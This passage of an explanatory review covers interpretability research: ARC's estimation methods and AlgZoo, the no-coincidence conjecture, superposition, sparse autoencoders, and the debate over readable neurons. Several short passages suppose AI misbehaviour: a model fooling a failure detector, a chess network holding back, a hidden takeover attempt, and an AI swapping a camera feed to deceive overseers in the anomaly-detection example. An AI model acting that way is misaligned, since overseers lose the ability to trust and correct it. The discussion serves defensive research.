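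In *Competing with sampling*, ARC describes a larger scheme in which developers would build a detector for catastrophic outputs, perhaps from other AI models. They would then search for input distributions on which the model seems likely to fail, and train it to lower its estimated failure rate on them. Better estimation would help when those failures are rare, but it wouldn't stop a model smarter than the detector from fooling it. ARC treats that as a separate problem.

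### Depth, speed and random weights

Cumulant propagation gets less accurate as a network gets deeper, because each layer's approximations feed into the next. Sampling doesn't have this problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, with L hidden layers, the mean squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ. By that formula, doubling the depth would multiply the fourth-order version's squared error by 16. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version was already worse than sampling. The theorem implies that it would be better than sampling again in a wide enough network, but doesn't give the width required.

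Using fewer operations doesn't always make the algorithm faster, either. On the graphics processors that Wu and colleagues used, it was faster than sampling for networks with two hidden layers but often slower for deeper ones. They blame unoptimised code, since a small fraction of the operations takes most of the time, and they expect better software to fix much of this.

ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the methods "break down as the depth grows" and invites outsiders to improve them. In the contest, run with the company AIcrowd, entrants get the weights of random ReLU networks and a limit on operations, and are scored on their estimates of the final layer's average activations. They may use any method, including sampling, though ARC said at the start that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

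So far the contest hasn't supported that expectation for deep networks. The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, and its best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. To give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep for the second phase, which closed to submissions on 17 October 2026.

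*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's review of the published entries, suggests that the advantage shrinks quickly as networks get deeper. It cites one team's finding that the organisers' third-order algorithm was 46 times better than sampling at a depth of 4, but only 1.3 times better, and unstable, at a depth of 32. The contestant wrote the review with the help of a language model. The top-ranked entrants hadn't published their methods, so the review can't rule out a better mechanistic algorithm.

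Several teams also used the calculations to make sampling more accurate. If the sampled inputs give a higher average activation in a middle layer than the calculated one, the sampler can adjust its estimate of the final layer to compensate. One team reported that this reduced the error by a factor of 2.39. The correction depends on the accuracy of the calculated average, so better cumulant propagation would improve these hybrid methods too.

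Even a complete solution for deep random networks wouldn't apply directly to a product, because no simple formula like the normal distribution describes users' prompts, and trained weights are far from random. In a trained network, some high-order cumulants that the algorithm would normally discard can become important. ARC hopes to use advice gathered during training to identify which ones to keep.

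## From random to trained networks: what the Alignment Research Center still has to show

ARC's estimates beat sampling on wide, shallow networks with random weights, where high-order correlations have little effect. Training can increase that effect. Suppose each of the 2.8 million third-order cumulants in a layer of 256 neurons shifts the next layer's average up or down by the same tiny amount. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel and the total is typically about 1,700 times a single shift (the square root of 2.8 million). If training makes every shift go the same way, the total is 2.8 million times a single shift. An algorithm that ignored these cumulants would then be nearly right before training and badly wrong afterwards.

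Training can also create a pattern that no low-order statistic reveals. For example, ten activations could each be 1 or −1, with any nine behaving like independent coin flips but the product of all ten always equal to −1. Every cumulant below the tenth order would then be the same as if all ten were independent. A neuron that fires only when all ten are 1 would never fire, but an estimate based on those cumulants would be that it fires on one in 1,024 inputs.

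ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction. Its results on random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate each time gradient descent changes the weights, and ARC expects that to be much harder.

### The price of solvable training

Theorists who study infinitely wide networks have already met a version of this problem. Take a network with n hidden neurons and weights of size about 1, whose output is the sum of the neurons' contributions divided by √n. To raise the output by 1, training has to move each weight by only about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons and 0.001 for a million. As n grows, the weights barely move from their starting values w₀, and a straight-line approximation becomes exact:

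f(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

Training then depends only on the kernel K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀), which measures how much a training step on x′ also changes the output for x. This kernel stays fixed throughout training, so for a squared-error loss theorists can write the trained network as a formula. Becker-Kahn cited this kernel, the neural tangent kernel, as a recent success, and *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) belongs to the same line of work. But if the hidden weights barely move, the hidden neurons still compute the random features they started with, so the theory can't describe how a network learns the waves it uses for clock addition.

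Dividing the output by the width n instead of √n restores feature learning. Each weight then has to move by about 1, however wide the network is, so the neurons change during training. The kernel changes with them, and theorists usually have to solve the resulting equations numerically. Other scalings restore feature learning in deeper networks, but their equations also usually need numerical solutions. ARC has likewise solved a case in which the network has learned nothing, and it still has to extend its methods to trained networks.

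### Recording structure as advice

ARC's proposed remedy is to follow a network's training. In "train and explain", ARC's name for this version of the matching sampling principle, a training algorithm T turns a random seed into a network's weights. An explaining algorithm E gets the same seed, so it can follow every step, and produces the advice. E may take no longer than T, up to a constant factor, and the resulting estimates have to match sampling on average over seeds. If explaining a network took exactly as much computation as training it, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

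Studying only the finished weights might not be enough, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled until its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. ARC hopes to record each structure, as "advice", before further training hides it. But developers often continue training an old model instead of starting afresh, and if nobody recorded advice the first time, they might have to train the model again from the beginning.

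ARC's best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression. It might describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. For instance, if every row of a weight table is a noisy copy of one of ten patterns, the advice could list the patterns and which one each row uses, and the estimator could treat the noise as random. ARC also considers AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set, so a short program and a random seed determine all its weights. But running that program means repeating the training, so useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

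These ideas are still rough. ARC has no non-trivial example of this kind that it fully understands, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

ARC also doesn't require the estimator to be able to check the advice. Suppose a training algorithm tries many seeds and keeps one that has an unusual average output by luck. The explainer has access to the training run and can report this, but it has no short proof. A safety reviewer would therefore have to trust the training record as well as the estimate.

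### A network with one trained layer

The first trained network that ARC has seriously attempted has a very wide hidden layer with random weights and a second layer trained by gradient descent. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work on this network.

ARC instead approximates the network's output, before its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. A simple case with a single standard normal input x is f = ax + b(x² − 1), which has mean 0, variance a² + 2b² and third cumulant 6a²b + 8b³. With many inputs, a becomes a list of numbers and b becomes a symmetric table B, and the third cumulant becomes 6aᵀBa + 8tr(B³), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Higher-degree terms need tables with three or more dimensions, and the cumulants become infinite sums of products of these tables.

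The tables fit in the advice if the hidden layer is wide enough, and ARC believes an explainer could learn them during training. Adding up the products is harder. As of November 2025, ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases. Even a full solution would apply only to networks whose first layer is untrained.

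### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo* is a public collection of tiny trained models that ARC offers as a test for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform four families of algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent most of its time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

These networks read one number at a time and keep a list of activations, h. For each new number x, the network replaces h with ReLU(Ah + bx), where A and b are trained weights. After the last number, another weight matrix turns h into a logit for each position.

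The smallest network ARC describes has ten parameters and takes two numbers as input. ARC understands it well enough to have built a perfect version by hand, in which the neurons' final values are ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the inputs 3 and 5, these values are 2 and 0, and the logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position, which holds the smaller number.

The trained version is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. The difference between its logits is px₁ − qx₂, where p and q are positive and depend on which of six wedges of the plane contains the input. In four of the wedges, knowing which of p and q is larger is enough to prove the answer right. In the other two, the network's accuracy depends on p and q being almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The mismatch makes the network wrong on a sliver covering about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane,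 which matches the measured error rate.

ARC now mostly judges its estimates against sampling, but it still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding. The total surprise should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the weights. (If one random setting in 2⁴⁰ would do the job, finding it takes 40 bits.) For the ten-parameter network, the account looks like this:

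| What the explanation has to check | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four entries of A is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of p and q is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| That p and q agree to one part in 2¹¹ in two wedges | 22 |
| Surprise left once these facts are known | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC thinks training plausibly needed about 40 bits to find these weights, so it counts the network as fully understood. Checking every wedge wouldn't count as understanding a much deeper network, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth and the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

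The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries, and it believes it more or less understands this network too.

ARC has not managed this for a 432-parameter network that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others compute similar maximums that exclude a different number. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the original network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to its design or account for the errors in its approximations.

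Testing the network on ten thousand random lists would give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching sampling here with a mechanistic estimate would be a major breakthrough. A commenter on the forum post *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) reported calculating the accuracy exactly from the weights, but kept the code private. The calculated figure agrees with a sampled one to six decimal places. This is a reason for caution, because sampling error would normally make two independently obtained figures differ slightly.

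### Do explanations always exist?

ARC's confidence that good advice exists comes from the no-coincidence principle, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed. The principle is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. A trained network's low loss is similar, because random weights would almost never produce it.

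Some unlikely things happen by chance. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit descriptions, and if each describes something with a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. The principle therefore has to be about coincidences too unlikely to arise this way.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which rearrange the strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and if the outputs were random, each output would end in n zeros with probability 1/2ⁿ. The chance that none would is about e^(−2ⁿ), or one in 10⁴⁴⁵ when n is 10. Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason, such as the one that flips every bit.

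ARC conjectures that some fast checking algorithm accepts every circuit with the property, given the right short piece of advice for that circuit, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. Raising 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. If NP = coNP were true, every true claim that "no input makes this circuit output 1" would have a short proof. The 1% allowance lets the algorithm accept good reasons that fall short of proof.

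The main evidence for the principle is that people have eventually found informal reasons for most surprising facts in mathematics. A possible exception is the Hadamard conjecture. This is the conjecture that for every multiple of four, there is a square table with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, whose rows are all perpendicular. Mathematicians widely expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason and didn't find one.

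ARC suspects that its conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. It may still be possible to refute the conjecture, and ARC says a refutation could lead it to change its research direction. *Amplifying the Computational No Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given one extra assumption, even a weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, so refuting a strong version would refute the weak one too.

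In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) ask when a wide random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs, as the random circuits seem to. If a neuron's values on two inputs have correlation k, the correlation one layer later is a polynomial or power series in k. Its constant term is the square of the activation function's mean divided by the mean of its square, with both means taken over a standard normal input.

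For ReLU the constant term is 0.32, so two uncorrelated inputs have correlations of 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three layers, and the correlation approaches 1 as more layers are added. Subtracting ReLU's average of 0.40 from its output removes the constant term. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 over three layers, and approaches zero. Dunbar and Aaronson use an approximation for wide networks to show that outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero. Tanh meets both conditions without adjustment.

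Dunbar and Aaronson then restate ARC's conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, where the coincidence is that no input made of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. This version seems to need repair, because the conjecture requires the property to be rarer than 1%. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs gives an all-negative output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so if the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property by chance. Requiring only half the outputs to be negative would fix this. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true, so their work offers a way to test the principle but isn't evidence for or against it.

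### Two bets

Even if every trained network has an explanation, finding it could take far more computation than training did. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. But he gives less than a 50% chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself. He sees some hope because mathematicians found many surprising facts by hand and could also explain them by hand. Gradient descent finds much more complicated things, so he reasons that perhaps it can find their explanations too.

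Researchers put substantial effort into explaining a 432-parameter network from AlgZoo and didn't succeed. This is a discouraging sign so far of how much work explanations take, though the researchers worked largely by hand, and ARC is betting on an automated search that nobody has built. In a reply to comments on Christiano's post, ARC said that it can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks", and that it is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

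Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include explaining trained models automatically, handling real-world data, and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months (between February and August 2027). As of early December 2026, ARC did not appear to have announced a technical result that settled either bet.

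He is pursuing the plan despite these odds because he considers it the best single backup if more conventional methods fail. Patel (2026) says in the introduction to a November interview, *Paul Christiano*, that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano had joined OpenAI's board by then.

### Objections from inside and outside

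David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he had become sceptical of its plans. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended his criticisms to readers. One is that an explainer might work on the wrong things. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. An explainer rewarded for finding deeper reasons could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that deceives people. ARC now says that the advice should capture all the structure the model has learned, and that the estimator would handle unstructured details by using more computation. This answers the objection, because nobody has to choose which facts to explain, but it makes the task larger.

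Matolcsi worried most about facts that come from the world. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of history, which its weights can't explain. An explanation of the model must therefore take some regularities in the data as given. But if it also takes as given that the model behaves well when asked to, it doesn't explain what matters for safety.

ARC replies that it would learn about the world's data from samples but insist on deduction for the model, because training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped the data in that way. Suppose inputs follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0, and a failure occurs whenever an input exceeds 3. Estimating the mean from samples and using it to calculate the failure rate takes about 70 times fewer samples than counting failures,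 for the same accuracy. This saving depends on the distribution being normal far from its centre, and nobody has such a formula for the distribution of users' prompts. ARC says it has spent very little time on this problem.

A third objection concerns what the estimator should estimate. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that whether an action is aligned depends on the circumstances and on what people wanted, and that analyzing the model's computation cannot reveal either. ARC concedes much of this. It needs a precise function that scores outputs or states of the world, and it calls this perhaps the most neglected part of its work. The function also has to distinguish making the world better from making the user believe it is better.

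ARC's reply about chess-playing networks illustrates what its methods could offer without a definition of deception. The estimator would give a lower probability of winning in games where the network holds back, but it would never label the network as "not trying". For a more dangerous model, people could estimate the probability that an incident would look horribly wrong if they investigated it. That probability should jump when the model attempts a takeover, unless the takeover is so well hidden that the investigation would find nothing.

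Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's idea for cases like that. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and its developers can see the diamond only through a camera. In training, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If the AI later replaces the camera feed with an old recording, the picture is the same but the reason for it has changed. Someone with an explanation of the normal cases could detect that this one needs a different explanation, even without knowing what tampering looks like. But this method might also flag harmless new situations, and ARC says nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to explain why models achieve low loss at all.

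## Superposition: a geometric theory of features, and the evidence against it

Most researchers who want to explain a large network start with its most obvious parts, its neurons. They had trouble early on with InceptionV1, an image classifier that was the field's first test case, because one of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. According to the superposition hypothesis, such neurons occur because a network represents more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions.

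The n activations in a layer define a point in n-dimensional space. Suppose each feature has a direction (W₁, W₂, …) and a strength on the current input (x₁, x₂, …). The activations are then x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, and later weights can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction (multiplying matching entries and adding the results). The readings are exact if the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, but n dimensions have room for only n perpendicular directions. If there are more features than that, some directions must overlap, and an active feature then disturbs the readings of features whose directions overlap with its own.

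A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, as the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. In a layer of two neurons, two features could lie along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular and there are only as many features as neurons.

### Room for more directions than dimensions

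Many more directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another than exactly perpendicular. One can build a random direction by setting each of its n entries to 1/√n or −1/√n with a coin toss. The dot product of two such directions is typically about 1/√n in size, and the chance that its size exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Summing this chance over all pairs shows that there can be at least e^(nε²/4) directions with no pairwise dot product larger than ε. For 10,000 neurons and ε = 0.1, that is about 72 billion directions, with every pair within six degrees of perpendicular.

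The overlaps do little harm if few features are active at once. With 20 active features of strength 1 in that layer, the reading of an inactive feature is a sum of 20 small random terms, typically about 0.045 in total. An active feature reads about 1, so a threshold of 0.5 easily separates the two. With 5,000 active features, the noise would be about 0.7 and the threshold would fail. Mathematicians call a more general version of this problem compressed sensing. They can recover a list of N numbers, only k of them nonzero, from a number of measurements proportional to k log(N/k), which may be far smaller than N.

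The smallest instructive case has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU corrects them to (1, 0, 0). If the first two are active, the readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1), which ReLU turns into (0.5, 0.5, 0). These are the right features at half their strength, but doubling every output would make the result wrong when only one feature is active. A slower algorithm could still recover (1, 1, 0), because no other input with a zero and no negative entries maps to the same point in the plane. If all three features are active, the directions cancel and every reading is zero, the same as when no features are active.

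### The toy models of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that gradient descent finds such arrangements. They generated lists of artificial features, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They trained networks to compress each list x into a shorter one, h = Wx, and reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Without the ReLU, networks kept only the most important features, as many as h had entries. With the ReLU, networks also kept extra features in overlapping directions once the features were sparse enough.

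The case of two equally important features that share a single number shows why. Let h = x₁ − x₂, so that the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the same two expressions as in the toy network that measures distance. The outputs are exact when only one feature is active. When both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error is p²/3. Keeping one feature and always guessing the average of the other gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without it, and sharing is better for any p below 4/7. Elhage and colleagues found an abrupt switch between the two strategies, both in calculations of this kind and in trained networks.

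Larger networks arranged their features in regular shapes, such as a pentagon for five features in two dimensions. When the researchers squeezed 400 features into 30 dimensions, they measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. The fractions clustered at particular values: ½ for features in opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles, and ¾ for tetrahedra. (For the triangle, the fraction is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼).) Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that some of this was peculiar to the toy model, and described part of it as seeming "too elegant to be true". Because they had put the features into the data themselves, they could be sure that superposition occurred in their networks. Its occurrence in language models remained a conjecture, and they acknowledged that little was known about which results would carry over.

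### Computing with overlapping features

Computing with features takes more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower limit on network size by counting. Suppose a network must rearrange m features, so that each input feature switches on a different output feature. There are m! possible rearrangements, and each requires different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits. For a million features, that is about 18.5 million bits. A single square table of weights, at 8 bits each, would then need roughly 1,500 rows, and so 1,500 neurons. The number of neurons needed to store sparse features grows only with log m.

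For the problems that Adler and Shavit study, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. This limit holds for any activation function, and similar limits hold even if the network is allowed some errors. Before this result, nobody had ruled out that the number of features could be exponential in n.

Other results show how close to the limit a network could get. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) acts as a logical AND of two yes-or-no features, because it is active only when both are present. Adler and Shavit constructed networks that compute m such ANDs without error, using on the order of √m log m neurons instead of one for each pair. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, allow small errors and add layers that correct them before they build up. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their networks of width d can imitate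 a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5 through many layers, so a network 10,000 neurons wide could imitate a circuit about a million wide.

All of this depends on features being either present or absent, and on very few being present at once. Adler and Shavit's construction can handle v active features, but the resources it needs grow by a factor on the order of v2ᵛ log m, and v2ᵛ is already 10,240 when v is 10. They report that one of their techniques later appeared in small networks trained in the ordinary way. That is encouraging for the theory, but it doesn't show how much a language model relies on anything similar.

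### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does hold sparse features in overlapping directions, a second network might learn to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations a, computes a much longer list f = ReLU(Ea + c), and rebuilds the activations as Df + d. Training minimises

|a − Df − d|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where the columns of D have length 1 and λ sets the penalty for active features. Each column of D is then a candidate for a feature's direction.

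One early sparse autoencoder split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Later work found about twelve million interpretable features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers thought they were probably still "orders of magnitude short" of finding them all, as Adler and Shavit recount. Sparse autoencoders also seemed to work on the field's oldest test case. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported curve detectors that filled gaps in the set researchers already knew.

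However, the training objective does not reward a sparse autoencoder for finding features that the original network uses. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained large sparse autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting weights, and only about 30% of the features matched. If the autoencoders were finding a fixed set of features in the network, many more should have matched. The same year, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and the team gave the technique lower priority. In November 2025 researchers at Transluce showed that circuits made of plain neurons could be as sparse and faithful as circuits made of autoencoder features, which weakened one of the main reasons for using those features.

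More recent work questions what the tool takes for granted. A sum like Df treats features as directions that add, and treats a stronger feature as a longer step in the same direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks depending on its length. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task, while their sum steered towards an unrelated third. Hewitt built these vectors for the purpose, so they may not resemble anything the model learned by itself. He knows the objection, and replies that nobody has given a definition of a "natural" direction that would exclude them. (Some features also lie along curves instead of single directions.)

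*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) argues that even a perfect list of features wouldn't make the weights easy to read. Features affect one another through the transformer's running vector, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Two unrelated features can therefore appear strongly connected just because the direction one writes to overlaps with the direction the other reads from. Anyone tracing a circuit from the weights would have to separate these accidental connections from the ones that matter.

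### "Already clean"

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped bring superposition into the field and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, announced that he had been wrong. His paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines a circuit in InceptionV1 that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector appeared to feed into a set of dog neurons. They had concluded that the network was storing the car signal across the dog neurons for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. He also knows of no other published circuit with the structure they had described.

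Cammarata then retrained the model with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. The two accounts make different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones instead covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

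He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons that pick up related triggers during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its triggers were unrelated.

For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can have negative as well as positive activations, and he counts the two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. He warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

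The second of these choices is more worrying. Cammarata says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. He may well be right, but a determined observer can find something in common between almost any two pictures. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University dismisses the essay as little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems easier.

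### Testing the neurons

The companion paper, published three weeks after Potts's remark, answers part of it with measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

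Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions on a second model. Using a description, the second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a rough description such as "Colorado" would rule out most random passages. Simulating the activations token by token is harder. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones repaired 73% of the restorable damage from deleting the neuron. The second model could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text. The researchers still found some neurons that were "genuinely polysemantic".

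*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests that earlier researchers should have looked at a neuron's effect on the output rather than the inputs that activate it. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it raised the score of the token "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

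The sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues came from a single model. A group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token if the loss was to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed went up:

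| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also notes that the model Goodfire tested has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting it raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. These results don't contradict the finding that most neurons have one main function, which the group plans to test separately. But they do mean that accounting for a single token in the largest Gemma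 3 model would require reading 286,000 neurons, even if each had a perfect label.

Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, an objection that also appears in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Nobody has defined a unit for measuring that percentage, so it is best read as an expression of how much remains to be understood. ARC's experience with AlgZoo supports him, since it couldn't fully explain a network with only 432 parameters.

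Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports his view that the work stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata accepts some of this criticism, saying that people have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

### Where superposition might still be

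The two sides may partly be describing different parts of the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a typical transformer to compress features into overlapping directions in its running vector, which has to hold many more of them, but not in its MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If she is right, Cammarata can read the neurons one at a time, but Turner and colleagues still have to deal with false connections between them.

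Architecture probably matters too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, the main directions of variation in the activations gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people found them easier to understand. By contrast, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLPs allow only a few neurons to be active at a time. Its neurons mostly have a single meaning, and a moderate increase in width makes up for the sparsity. The paper also traces how compression produces polysemantic neurons in this model, so the effect that Elhage and colleagues described isn't confined to artificial data.

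Nobody in this dispute has found a mistake in the mathematics. Three directions in a plane do interfere as described, and Adler and Shavit's counting argument holds for any network that performs their tasks. These results show what a network could do if its features were sparse and numerous enough. Researchers then spent several years building tools on the assumption that real networks do this in their neurons, based on a few examples that one of the discoverers now interprets differently. A correct theorem about superposition did not prevent that error, because the doubtful step was assuming that real networks meet the theorem's conditions.

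Readable neurons have already been somewhat useful for safety work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted in a model through further training. The researchers could compare each neuron with its counterpart from before that further training, but if a model became deceptive during its original training, its developers would have no clean version to compare it with.

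It is also unclear which texts the descriptions cover. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average, so the activations that Tigges and colleagues set to zero could matter a great deal on a rare text without anyone noticing.

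## Shapes in a network's activations: belief states and counting

The theory of superposition starts from how a network might store its features, but researchers can also start from the data. If they know the process that produces a stream of symbols, they can calculate what an ideal predictor has to keep track of, then look for the corresponding geometry in a network's activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They took their prediction from computational mechanics, a theory of how much of a process's past matters for predicting its future.

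### Keeping track of a hidden state

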